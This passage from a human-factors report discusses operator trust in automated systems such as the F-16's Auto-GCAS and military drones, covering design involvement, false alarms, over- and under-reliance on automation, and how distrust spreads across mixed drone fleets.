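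Most of the squadron pilots had no part in the design, yet they generally accepted the system. If involvement created trust by giving people a sense of ownership, these pilots should have been much harder to convince. Involvement seems more likely to have helped by improving the system, especially by showing engineers when an automatic recovery would annoy a pilot. However, squadron pilots may also have been reassured that other fighter pilots had tested it, which would be a separate benefit of involvement.

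A stronger test would give the same finished control station to two groups of operators, only one of which had helped design it. Because the equipment would be identical, any difference in acceptance would come from taking part in the design. Researchers would need a second comparison to measure how operators' involvement affects the station itself. People who had helped design neither station would test one designed with operators and one designed without them. No programme described here made either comparison.

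Involving the wrong users could also mislead designers. Test pilots know much more about aircraft than newly trained drone operators, and a few enthusiastic volunteers may tolerate an awkward display. Ground controllers do not operate the drone, but Macdonald and Schneider's survey suggests that their acceptance matters as much as the crew's. The depot's designers should therefore consult the guards at the gate as well as the two operators.

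### Attitudes and behaviour in the field and the laboratory

People can trust a system and still rely on it in the wrong way. A pilot who gives Auto-GCAS the highest ratings might also use its arrows to fly dangerously low. Only the flight data could reveal this, for example if pilots began flying closer to the ground after the system was introduced, because a record of when the system was on would look normal.

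Relying too little on automation can be as serious as relying on it too much. ASASI cites the crash of a UH-60M Black Hawk, which killed seven Marines and four Louisiana guardsmen, as an example of reluctance to use automation. One crash cannot show how common this reluctance is, and a crew under pressure may fail to engage automation for reasons other than distrust. But a questionnaire before the flight might not have predicted what the crew did.

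Field found that what people said about technology differed from the attitudes that seemed to underlie it. This agrees with the simulator experiment by Rebensky and colleagues, in which behaviour differed between arrangements but trust ratings did not.

The field results support the laboratory findings on false alarms more clearly than any others. Students in simulators stopped believing alerts that were often wrong, and test pilots named freedom from false alarms as the main reason they trusted Auto-GCAS. This agreement is reassuring because the people, tasks and risks were so different. But it depends partly on the pilots' own explanations, and they may not have known everything that influenced them.

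Results on how distrust spreads are less consistent. Some laboratory research has found that one unreliable device lowers people's trust in reliable devices beside it. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes a small 2024 simulation in which fighter pilots worked with both reliable and unreliable drones. The pilots told them apart, and working with an unreliable drone increased their workload but did not reduce their trust in the others. Joseph Lyons, one of the researchers, said the result needed replication. If it holds, an army could keep a mixed fleet in service while it repairs a faulty drone, provided the display clearly identifies each drone.

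People also learn about a system differently in the laboratory and in the field. Volunteers in a simulator see it succeed and fail, but most F-16 pilots have never needed Auto-GCAS to save them, so they judge it from training, the displays and other pilots' accounts. A model that updates trust after each success or failure may suit the patrol drones, whose alerts an operator checks every night, but it is less suited to a system that acts once in a career.
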